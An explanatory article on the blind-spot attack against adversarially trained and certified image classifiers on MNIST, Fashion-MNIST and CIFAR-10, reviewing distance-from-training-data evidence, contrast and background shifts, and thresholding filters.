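# The Blind-Spot Attack and the Limits of Adversarial Training

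## What does adversarial training protect, and for which inputs?

Adversarial training trains an image classifier to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. An algorithm searches for the most damaging small change to each training image, and the model learns from the damaged image instead of the clean one. This is one of the strongest defences of its kind, but the algorithm searches only around the training images. A model can therefore be well defended around those images and badly defended around others that it still classifies correctly. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the blind-spot attack, which exploits this weakness.

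### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. Most of the work discussed here measures the change with the ℓ∞ norm, which for an image is the largest change to any single pixel. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed under this measure.

In a greyscale image whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an attacker with a budget of ε = 0.1 can change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.1. A pixel at 0.45 can move anywhere between 0.35 and 0.55, while a pixel at 0.95 can move only between 0.85 and the maximum of 1. The attack is powerful because it can change every pixel at once, each in its own direction. If a model's score for the digit 7 is roughly a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with weights of +0.05 or −0.05, moving one pixel by 0.1 changes the score by only 0.005. Moving all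 784 by 0.1, each in the harmful direction, changes it by 3.92, which may well be enough to change the answer.

### Training on the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the defence its standard mathematical form:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

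Here x is an image and y its correct label, 𝒟 is the distribution these pairs come from, θ are the model's parameters, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. S is the set of allowed changes δ, in this case all those within the budget ε. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. If the whole expression were near zero, almost no image from 𝒟 would have an adversarial example within the budget.

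No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of it is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel, and the sign of that entry shows whether brightening or darkening the pixel raises the loss. The attacker moves each pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel's total change then exceeds the budget, the projection Π reduces it to the maximum allowed.

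On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the budget was 0.3 and the step 0.01. The attack starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats the step 40 times. If a pixel's original value was 0.20 and the attack has already pushed it to 0.495, a positive gradient takes it to 0.505, and the projection brings it back to 0.50, the highest value the budget allows. Another pixel, now at 0.30 with a negative gradient, simply moves to 0.29.

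In each training update, the trainer runs PGD on every image in a batch, computes the gradient of the loss at the perturbed images with respect to the parameters θ, and moves θ a small step against that gradient. Danskin's theorem shows that this lowers the worst-case loss if the functions are smooth and the maximisers are exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, so Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on perturbed training images fell steadily during training.

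They also had to show that PGD comes close to the true worst case, because a model trained against a weak attack may learn to resist only that attack. Networks they trained against a one-step attack at large budgets had no resistance to PGD. For each of five images from MNIST and from the photo collection CIFAR-10, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence, though not proof, that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better.

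### The training set and everything else

The expectation in the first formula runs over every image the model might meet, and nobody can compute it. The quantity that training actually lowers is an average over the n training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

The first quantity is the population robust loss, and the second is the training-set robust loss. Driving the second to zero does not limit the first, as an example with a single "pixel" shows. Suppose inputs below 0.6 belong to class A and the rest to class B. The training set has two points, 0.2 (class A) and 0.9 (class B), and ε is 0.1. A model that answers A below 0.45 and B otherwise is correct everywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 0.8 to 1.0, so no allowed attack on the training set causes an error. The model also correctly classifies the input 0.40 as A. But a change of 0.06,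 which is within the budget, moves that input to 0.46, where the model answers B although the true class is still A.

The same thing happens on a larger scale with real images, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Training constrains the model's answers in a small box around each training image. A new image has its own box, and wherever that box extends outside the training boxes, the defence depends on how the network extrapolates. The training average is also a biased estimate of the population average, because the trainer chose θ to make the training average small.

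How well robustness extends from training images to test images has to be measured, and it depends heavily on the data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it fitted the entire training set even under attack, but it classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. On MNIST, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack was small. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, later showed that further training can lower the robust loss on the training set while raising it on the test set. As the robust training loss of a CIFAR-10 network kept falling, its error on attacked test images rose from 43.2% to 51.4%.

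In both experiments, the test images came from the same collection as the training images. In use, a model may also receive inputs that differ systematically from its training data, which is called distribution shift. Mądry and Kolter stress this limitation of supervised learning in their 2018 tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*.

A certified defence can prove, for a given input, that no change within the budget alters the model's answer. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) does this by building a larger, simpler region that contains all the outputs the network could produce for permitted changes to an image. If the answer is the same throughout that region, it is the same for every permitted change. Because the region is larger than the set of possible outputs, some safe images fail the check. Passing the check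 proves that the answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong.

Training such a network minimises the worst loss over the larger region, but again only for training images. Wong and Kolter obtained an MNIST network with a provable test error below 5.8% at ε = 0.1, a figure that comes from running the check on each test image. Anyone can run the same check on a new image, and if it passes, the proof is equally valid. But the method does not guarantee that new images will pass, which is why Zhang and colleagues count certified defences among those with blind spots.

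### How strong the defence looked in 2018

Three image datasets recur in this work, each with 10,000 test images. MNIST contains 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows clothing. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32-pixel colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.

The defence looked nearly successful on MNIST. When Mądry and colleagues attacked an ordinary network with a single gradient step at ε = 0.3, its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4%. Their adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy (the share of all test images that a model classifies correctly even under attack) of 89.3% against their strongest version of PGD. They then released a network of this kind and invited others to break it. By the time of the blind-spot paper, the best attack was from Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, and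 it reduced the network's accuracy to 88.79%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a drop from about 98% to 88%. When submissions closed in 2022, the lowest accuracy on the leaderboard in *MNIST challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) was 88.00%, so years of further effort had lowered it by less than one point.

Attacks on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy several times as much as attacks on MNIST, with about a tenth of the perturbation budget. A 20-step PGD attack cut accuracy from 87.3% to 45.8%, and Zheng and colleagues reduced a released network's accuracy to 44.71%. The budget allowed each pixel to change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.03 on the scale used for MNIST.

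### Attacks that do not start from a test image

All these attacks begin with a test image and stay within ε of it. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the starting image. They trained a generative adversarial network, a model that turns random numbers and a chosen label into a synthetic image, and searched for random numbers that produced images the target classifier got wrong. They also steered the search toward images that a separate classifier assigned to the intended label, so that an image meant to be a 3 would tend to look like one. Because this didn't guarantee a correct image, five crowd workers labelled each one, and the researchers counted an attack as successful only if most of the workers saw the intended digit.

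The attack succeeded 85.2% of the time against the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, while the best published attack within the budget succeeded 10.4% of the time. Song and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because their attack aimed at a particular wrong label and was not bound by the budget. The attack succeeded 88.8% of the time against Wong and Kolter's certified network. That network's certificate remains valid because it covers small changes to a given image, and the attack did not start from one.

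Zhang and colleagues attribute this result to the search finding valid images in regions where training data are sparse and the defence is weak. Some later evidence fits this explanation. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, a 2019 follow-up, reports that adversarial training quickly defends against the attack, because the generator stays fixed and the classifier can learn to be correct in the space that the attack searches. However, the paper's own attack, whose generator adapts to the classifier, still succeeded.

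The reading is also less secure for two other reasons. First, it assumes that the generated images are ordinary members of the true distribution, but when people saw a generated image from the attacks on certified networks beside a real one, they identified the generated one more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Second, thin coverage cannot fully explain why classifiers fail on valid images. In *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks*, Madan et al. (2025) trained models on half a million images that sampled camera positions and lighting evenly. They could still find a misclassified image within the range of the training data in over 71% of cases by moving only the camera.

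### What counts as a blind spot

The images of Song and colleagues are themselves misclassified. Zhang and colleagues instead require a blind-spot image to be valid, meaning that people recognise it easily, and to be classified correctly by the model. It must also be easy to attack, meaning that a simple gradient-based method finds an adversarial example a small distance away despite the adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues add that such images lie far from the training data, but this is their explanation of the weakness and needs separate testing.

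A blind-spot image is therefore not an adversarial example, and a test of ordinary accuracy would not reveal a problem with it. The attacker first moves a valid image x to another valid image x′ in a blind spot, then runs an ordinary attack on x′. On MNIST, a slight change of contrast and background is enough for the first step. The budget ε limits only the second step, so the final image may lie further than ε from x. Zhang and colleagues accept that this goes beyond the threat adversarial training was designed to counter. In the one-pixel case above, 0.40 is the blind-spot input and 0.46 is the adversarial example.

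## Are test images far from the training data easier to attack?

Zhang and colleagues first used test images with unaltered contrast and background to test whether distance from the training data explains the weakness. They measured each image's distance from the training set, attacked the image, and checked whether attacks succeeded more often on the more distant images.

### Measuring the distance

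The simplest way to compare two images is pixel by pixel, but the result often doesn't reflect how similar their content is. For example, an image might show a white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, on a black background. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels between black and white, for an ℓ2 (straight-line) distance of √40, or about 6.3. Erasing the stroke changes only 20 pixels, for a distance of about 4.5. By this measure, the original image is closer to a blank image than to a slightly shifted copy of itself.

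Zhang and colleagues therefore compare features, the numbers that a trained network computes from an image in one of its later layers. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST they take the first fully connected layer, and for CIFAR-10 the last pooling layer. If h(x) is the list of features of a test image x, its distance to the training data is

$$D(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\lVert h(x)-h(x_{(i)})\big\rVert_2$$

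where x₍₁₎ to x₍ₖ₎ are the k training images with the most similar features. The main experiments use k = 5.

Suppose there are only two features and five training images, at (2, 2), (3, 1), (0, 1), (2, 3) and (5, 5). A test image at (2, 1) lies 1, 1, 2, 2 and 5 away from them, so its average distance is 11/5 = 2.2. For a test image at (10, 1), the average is about 7.9. The formula ignores labels, so a handwritten 4 that looks like a 9 will count as well covered if it has five close neighbours, even if they are all 9s.

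Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate the density of the training data directly in feature space. This worked poorly, because the features have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

### Success rates rise with distance

They attacked the images with Carlini and Wagner's (C&W) method, which uses optimisation to look for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. An attack succeeded if that change stayed below the budget used in training. They attacked only images that the model classified correctly, then sorted these images into bins by distance from the training data. For each bin, they calculated the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked images for which the attack succeeded.

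On all three datasets, the success rate tended to rise with distance, and most of the successful attacks were on the more distant images. The trend was similar whether the features came from an adversarially trained network or an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, it also held when k was raised to 10, 100 and 1,000. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network on German traffic signs and found that, as with the CIFAR-10 network, attacks succeeded much more often at larger distances. They report very similar results for a small certified network on CIFAR-10.

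The trend therefore does not depend on one dataset or one value of k, though its strength is unclear. Zhang and colleagues call the correlation strong but show it only in bar charts, with no coefficient, and some bins at the largest distances held too few images to plot.

### Comparing whole datasets

They also asked whether datasets whose test images lie further from the training images are harder to defend. For this they used the Kullback–Leibler (K-L) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For each class, they extracted the features of all training and test images and used t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional data as a low-dimensional map, to reduce them to a few dimensions. They then placed a small Gaussian bump on every point of the map and added the bumps up, which gave one smooth density, P, for the training images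 and another, Q, for the test images. The divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\int P(z)\,\big[\ln P(z)-\ln Q(z)\big]\,dz$$

where z is a position on the map, and the result is averaged over the classes. The table also gives the average distance between test images and training data, rescaled so that datasets with different features can be compared.

| Dataset | Budget ε | Attack success rate | K-L, adversarially trained features | K-L, ordinary features | Rescaled distance |
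|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 6.4% | 0.046 | 0.058 | 0.4233 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 9.7% | 0.119 | 0.095 | 0.3993 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 37.9% | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.6715 |

The attack success rates follow the order of the divergences, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that Fashion-MNIST is the easiest of the three datasets to defend because its data are the most concentrated. The evidence is weak, because three datasets would fall into the same order by chance one time in six. The rescaled distance, which is closer to the measure in the first experiment, is larger for Fashion-MNIST than for MNIST, even though attacks on Fashion-MNIST succeed less often.

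The attacker could also change a Fashion-MNIST pixel by only a third as much as an MNIST pixel, because training with a larger budget would have lowered the Fashion-MNIST model's accuracy too much. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, trained networks on both datasets with the same procedure and a budget of 0.3, and the order reversed. Their attack lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 65.3% on Fashion-MNIST, but only from 99.2% to 95.1% on MNIST.

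The divergence is a poor measure of blind spots. t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together and does not preserve density. The formula also gives most weight to regions where training images are common, but they are rare in blind spots. Suppose 1% of training images and 10% of test images fall in a blind spot. The divergence is then 0.07, but swapping training and test in the formula gives 0.14.

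Zhang and colleagues also state that about half of the CIFAR-10 test images already lie in blind spots, but they don't say how far from the training data an image must be to count. The best attacks of the time cut accuracy from about 87% to about 45%, so they defeated about half of the correctly classified images. Zhang and colleagues seem to have inferred that images were in blind spots from the success of these attacks. If so, their figure can't also be used as evidence that blind spots make attacks succeed.

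### Distant or merely ambiguous?

Unusual images are often ambiguous. A sloppy 4 may be far from the training images and also look a little like a 9, so even a very good model could not keep its decision boundary far from it. Attacking only correctly classified images does not remove this problem, because a correctly classified image can still be close to the boundary.

*Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot, 2019) compares five measures of how well a dataset represents each image. One is the size of the smallest adversarial change. Others include how much a model's output shifts after further training on other images, and how well differently trained models agree. The measures correlate strongly on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which supports a link between rarity and vulnerability without relying on distances between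 features.

But the rare images were often also confusing. Many of the poorly represented "shirts" in Fashion-MNIST belong among the T-shirts or dresses. When people saw nine MNIST digits of one class and picked the worst example, 25% of their choices came from the 10% of images that were easiest to attack. The digit 1 was an exception to the general pattern. Models classified it with very high confidence, yet small changes were enough to turn it into another digit.

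*Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (Raina and Gales, 2023) showed that a trained detector can pick out easily attacked images for a network that wasn't used to train it. Some of an image's vulnerability therefore carries over between networks, as it would if the cause were either rarity or ambiguity. The detector also did better than measures based on a model's uncertainty, so comparing only images with equal confidence would not show which of the two is the cause.

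The best independent evidence for the distance explanation comes from *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021). They identified rare images in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, without measuring distance. For each training image, they calculated how much the probability that a network classifies it correctly rises when the image is included in training. A large rise means that the network has to memorise the image, because it can't learn the answer from the other images. They called a training image atypical if the rise was above 0.15, which was true of about 40% of them. A test image is atypical if the network needs one of these training images to classify it correctly.

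After adversarial training, a network classified about 40% of the atypical test images correctly, but only about 10% under attack. For typical images, the figures were 85% and 44%. The attack succeeded on roughly three-quarters of the correctly classified atypical images and about half of the typical ones. During training, accuracy on the atypical test images rose gradually to 40%, while accuracy under attack stayed near 10%. The network learned to classify these images correctly without learning to resist attack, which is how Zhang and colleagues describe a blind spot. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites the same experiment on this point.

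Another result from Xu and colleagues fits the explanation less well. When they left all atypical images out of training, robust accuracy on the typical test images rose from 44% to 52%. The typical training images were the same in both runs, so coverage of the typical test images had not improved. They suggest that some atypical images make classes harder to tell apart. For example, one plate in the dataset looks much like an apple, and a network that memorises it becomes worse at distinguishing plates from apples.

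### The same images with different pixel values

Ding and colleagues kept the content of the images fixed and changed how their pixel values were distributed. They trained a new network on each altered dataset and altered the test images in the same way, so each network was tested on the kind of image it had been trained on.

MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, while CIFAR-10 pixels take many intermediate values. Ding and colleagues made each dataset more like the other. They blurred the edges of the digits, using larger and larger filters, and they "saturated" the photographs by pushing every pixel value x towards 0 or 1:

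$$\hat x=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}+\tfrac12$$

Pixel values do not change at p = 2, but at p = 16 a pixel at 0.60 moves to about 0.91. MNIST was also converted to a version with only black and white pixels.

| Dataset version | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black and white only | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
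| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, strongest blur | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

Ordinary networks did about equally well on every version of a dataset, so the tasks remained about equally hard. But robust accuracy varied by 15 points on MNIST and 46 on CIFAR-10.

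Ding and colleagues did not measure distances between features, and their changes may have altered those distances. So thin coverage could still be part of the cause on CIFAR-10. The network trained on the original photographs had a robust accuracy of 90.3% on its training images but only 43.2% on test images, so most of its vulnerability to attack appeared only on new images.

The blurred digits are harder to explain this way. The strongest blur reduced robust accuracy on the training images themselves from 99.3% to 85.3%. Adversarial training had included perturbed versions of every one of those images, so distance from the training data cannot account for the drop. Robust accuracy on the MNIST versions levelled off at about 27,000 training images, so adding more data did not help much.

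Ding and colleagues also give a mathematical example with no training set at all. Suppose images of d pixels are spread evenly over all possible combinations of brightness. If the class depends on whether the first pixel is brighter than ½, an attacker can defeat a perfect classifier only when that pixel is within ε of ½, which happens for a share 2ε of images. If the class depends instead on whether the average brightness exceeds ½, the share is at least

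$$1-\frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}$$

With 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, the attack succeeds on 20% of images in the first case and at least 96.8% in the second. The second figure is higher because the average of the pixels is nearly always close to ½, and the attacker can change all of them at once. Both classifiers label every unattacked image correctly, so the difference comes entirely from how the classes are arranged in the space of images.

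For the real datasets, Ding and colleagues could not find a single cause. Pixels near 0 or 1 leave an attacker less room, but allowing the attack to go outside the valid range did not produce the difference they expected. Robustness tended to increase with the distance between classes, but not reliably. When they rescaled the contrast of the original and the black-and-white digits to match the distance between classes in a blurred version, robustness still differed. The networks' predictions stayed the same under attack for 91.3% of the blurred digits, 94.6% of the rescaled originals and 98.6% of the rescaled black-and-white digits.

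### Density and the separation of classes

Nobody seems to have repeated the original distance measurement on newer networks. Later work studies density more broadly, and much of it finds that density matters together with the separation between classes. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) analyzes this theoretically. Several earlier proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable assume that the data are widely spread. Those proofs don't apply if each class is confined to small regions, but a robust classifier is guaranteed only if the regions of different classes are also well separated.

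Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 57 papers on how data affect robustness in *It Is All About Data* and found that robust accuracy tends to be higher when classes are denser. They also warn that most of these papers study one property of the data at a time, although the properties are hard to change independently. The blind-spot explanation is about the images an attack starts from, but some of the work on density is about where the altered images end up. For example, *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) reports that an attack usually moves an image into a region of lower density.

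An experiment that deliberately raises density is more informative than a correlation. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines density as the number of training images per unit of volume in feature space and introduces a training loss that gathers each class around a chosen centre. According to Xiong and colleagues, this loss improved robustness both with and without adversarial training. But the method also places the centres as far apart as possible, so the improvement may come from the denser classes, the wider gaps between them, or both.

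## Why does a small change in contrast and background defeat the defence?

In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues lowered the contrast of the test images before attacking them, and in some versions also lightened the background. On MNIST, this raised the attack success rate from under 10% to almost 100%, though the model still classified the altered images correctly before they were attacked. They conclude that the altered images lie in blind spots, but their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the alteration lets the attacker move further from the original image than training allowed for.

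### Scaling and shifting the pixels

The alteration replaces each pixel value x with

$$x'=\alpha x+\beta$$

where pixels run from −0.5 (black) to 0.5 (white). The factor α, slightly below 1, reduces the contrast. The constant β is either zero or a small positive number that brightens every pixel equally.

With α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, the strongest setting, a black pixel becomes 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.15 = −0.20 and a white pixel becomes 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.50. On the scale from 0 to 1, the background rises from 0 to 0.30, a dark grey, and the strokes stay at 1. If β is 0, the background becomes 0.15 and the strokes become 0.85.

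Zhang and colleagues then ran the C&W attack on x′ and measured how far the attacked image was from x′. They started each search from both a noisy copy of the image and a uniform grey image, in case misleading gradients near one starting point weakened the attack.

The paper reports attack success at two thresholds. The first is the training budget, ε = 0.3. The second is αε, which is stricter and equals 0.21 at α = 0.7. It allows for the lower contrast: scaling shrinks the gap between stroke and background from 1 to α, so a change of 0.3 is larger relative to the gap. If a model undid the scaling before classifying, a change of αε in x′ would become a change of ε in x, and attacks should succeed about as often as on the original images. The match would not be exact, because an attacker can darken a grey background pixel but not a black one.

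| α | β | Black becomes | White becomes | Accuracy | Success at 0.3 | Success at αε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 98.2% | 9.70% | 9.70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 98.3% | 75.20% | 15.20% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.50% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 98.4% | 94.85% | 52.30% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 1 | 98.5% | 99.55% | 95.45% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 98.4% | 98.60% | 82.45% |
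| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

Accuracy never moves by more than 0.3 points. The mildest alteration, which is hard to notice by eye, raises the attack's success rate to 75.2% at the full threshold of 0.30. At 0.27 the rate is only 15.2%, so for 60% of the images the smallest change the attack found was between 0.27 and 0.30. The alteration in the last row is hardly slight, since the background is visibly grey, but the digit is still easy to read.

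The background seems to matter more than the strokes. Two settings have a background of 0.10, and their success rates at 0.3 are almost the same with strokes at 1 (93.65%) and at 0.90 (94.85%).

### Fashion-MNIST and the certified networks

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Fashion-MNIST and on two kinds of certified network. One came from Wong and Kolter, and the other used a method by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi that limits the ℓ2 length of the attacker's change instead of the largest change to any pixel. The table shows the strongest setting in these tests, α = 0.9 and β = 0.05.

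| Network and dataset | Budget | Accuracy, original → altered | Success, original | Success at ε, altered | Success at αε, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 86.1% → 86.2% | 6.40% | 62.60% | 55.95% |
| Wong and Kolter, MNIST | 0.1 | 97.5% → 97.4% | 2.15% | 86.35% | 80.70% |
| Wong and Kolter, Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 79.1% → 79.2% | 6.85% | 69.95% | 65.20% |
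| Sinha and colleagues, MNIST | 2 (ℓ2) | 98.7% → 98.4% | 12.20% | 58.90% | 45.60% |
| Sinha and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | 2 (ℓ2) | 88.5% → 87.8% | 31.40% | 69.10% | 62.85% |

None of these attacks breaks a certificate. Wong and Kolter's certificate for an image x covers every image within 0.1 of x, but the attacked image can be up to 0.20 away because the alteration and the attack can each move it by 0.10. A check on the altered image x′ would fail wherever the attack succeeded, so a user who ran the check on each incoming image would get a warning, which adversarial training alone does not provide.

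### The distances barely change

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a defender could detect the altered images by their distance from the training data. They plotted this distance for the original and altered test images, with β = 0 for both datasets and α = 0.7 for MNIST and 0.9 for Fashion-MNIST. The two sets of distances were too similar to reliably tell the altered images from the originals. Yet the same alterations raised the attack's success rate from 9.7% to 98.6% on MNIST and from 6.4% to 25.7% on Fashion-MNIST.

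On MNIST, changing the contrast and background raises vulnerability about tenfold, with almost no change in the images' distance from the training data. Zhang and colleagues present this as a problem for detection, but it is also a problem for their explanation that blind spots lie far from the training data. Either the distance measure misses something important about the altered images, or distance is not the cause. Zhang and colleagues allow for the first possibility, noting that a shift in the inputs may not be detectable in a network's features.

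### Adding the two changes together

A calculation that is not in their paper, but uses only its published figures, points to another cause. It measures the attacked image's distance from the original image x instead of from x′. On the scale from 0 to 1, the alteration moves a pixel by at most

$$b=0.5\,(1-\alpha)+\beta$$

and black pixels move by exactly this amount. If the attack may then change each pixel by up to a threshold τ, the final image can lie as far as b + τ from the original. At α = 0.9 and β = 0, for example, b is 0.05, so the limit is 0.35 for the full threshold and 0.32 for the stricter one. Sorting all the MNIST results by this total gives the following table.

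| Largest total change | Alteration + attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 + 0.30 | 9.70% |
| 0.32 | 0.05 + 0.27 | 15.20% |
| 0.34 | 0.10 + 0.24 | 52.30% |
| 0.35 | 0.05 + 0.30 | 75.20% |
| 0.36 | 0.15 + 0.21 | 82.45% |
| 0.37 | 0.10 + 0.27 | 82.50% |
| 0.40 | 0.10 + 0.30 | 93.65% and 94.85% |
| 0.44 | 0.20 + 0.24 | 95.45% |
| 0.45 | 0.15 + 0.30 | 98.60% |
| 0.50 | 0.20 + 0.30 | 99.55% |
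| 0.51 | 0.30 + 0.21 | 99.95% |
| 0.60 | 0.30 + 0.30 | 99.95% |

The success rate never falls as the total allowed change (the alteration plus the attack) rises, and in every altered case this total exceeds the 0.3 used in training. An alteration of 0.15 followed by an attack of up to 0.21 works about as well as an alteration of 0.10 followed by an attack of up to 0.27. The rate also never falls as the total rises for Wong and Kolter's networks on either dataset. For the adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST network it falls once, slightly, from 19.15% to 18.55% as the total rises from 0.14 to 0.145.

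The calculation also explains why the alteration doesn't affect accuracy. On its own, it never moves a pixel by more than the training budget. It moves pixels by at most 0.30 on MNIST, and by at most 0.10 for the other networks whose budget limits the largest pixel change. So x′ is one of the changed images that the defence is supposed to handle. If Wong and Kolter's check passes for x, it guarantees that the network gives x′ the same answer. The attack then starts from x′, near the edge of the protected region around x, and moves out of that region.

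For the network of Sinha and colleagues, the alteration alone can exceed the ℓ2 limit of 2. If 600 of an image's 784 pixels are black, raising each by 0.10 gives an ℓ2 change of 0.10 × √600, or about 2.45.

The ordering alone doesn't prove that total change is the cause, because larger alterations also go with higher success rates at a fixed threshold, as the blind-spot explanation would predict. Attacks on unaltered images test the cause more directly. Mądry and colleagues attacked their MNIST network with budgets larger than the one used in training, and its accuracy dropped sharply at budgets just above 0.3.

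Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) measured this drop in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*. They ran a range of attacks on one of the networks that Mądry's group had released and recorded the smallest successful change for each image. The network classified 88% of images correctly at a budget of 0.3, but the median smallest change was 0.34, so about half of the images failed by that point. In the blind-spot experiment, the attack's success rate at a total of 0.34 was 52.3%. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because Schott and colleagues also counted images that the network got wrong without an attack. Still, they found about the same weakness at about the same distance without changing the contrast.

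### Filters that block dark pixels

The parameters of the attacked network suggest why its defence ends so abruptly. Zhang and colleagues used the "secret" MNIST network from the public challenge, which Mądry and colleagues had already inspected. Its first layer has 32 filters, small grids of weights that the network slides across the image. Adversarial training had left only three in use, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter does not combine neighbouring pixels. It turns each pixel value p, on the scale from 0 to 1, into

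$$\max(0,\;wp-c)$$

where w is the weight and c is a constant, both positive. The output is zero for every pixel darker than c/w, which makes this a thresholding filter.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained an MNIST network of the same design and found filters with a cutoff equal to the largest pixel change allowed in training. With a cutoff of 0.3, an attacker who raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 changes nothing after the first layer. Most MNIST pixels are black, so the filters block most of the attack. But if the background starts at 0.05, the same attack raises it to 0.35 and the filter produces a non-zero output. If the background starts at 0.30, any brightening does so.

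This would also explain why the distances are nearly constant. A background of 0.15 is below the cutoff, so the filter outputs zero for it, as it does for black. If the features used to measure distance come from a network with such filters, the new background will hardly change them. The network can therefore still give the right answer, and the distance can stay almost the same, even though the attacker needs only half as large a change to reach the cutoff.

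Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, also found these filters in another MNIST network and linked them to weakness against attacks that limit the change in other ways. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, a network trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel was 91.1% accurate under such attacks, but only 11.3% accurate when the attack instead limited the ℓ2 length of the change to 2.

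But thresholding is only part of the defence. Mądry and colleagues also found sparse weights in the second layer and unusual settings in the last layer. When they built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. They don't list the secret network's exact cutoffs, so the evidence for a match with 0.3 comes from Tramèr and Boneh's network and the sharp drop in accuracy.

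### A defence suited to black backgrounds

Thresholding works on MNIST because nearly all pixels are close to black or white. Schott and colleagues trained and tested an ordinary network on digits with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1. Without adversarial training, it classified 64% of attacked images correctly at a budget of 0.3, compared with 0% for the same kind of network without rounding. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a toy model that resists changes of up to about 0.5 per pixel in the same way. Its answer stays the same even when the change makes the image look like a different digit to a person.

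Certified training also benefits from rounding pixels to 0 or 1. Using Wong and Kolter's method, Ding and colleagues got a provable error of 3.00% on the rounded digits, compared with 37.70% on the original digits.

If the defence depends on dark backgrounds, brightening them enough should cause errors without any attack. Mu and Gilmer (2019) tested this in *MNIST-C* with 15 distortions that leave the digits readable. Two of their networks had been adversarially trained with PGD.

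| Distortion | Ordinary network | First PGD-trained network | Second PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.22% | 98.40% | 98.45% |
| Brightness | 97.32% | 44.64% | 10.36% |
| Fog | 91.68% | 65.21% | 50.08% |
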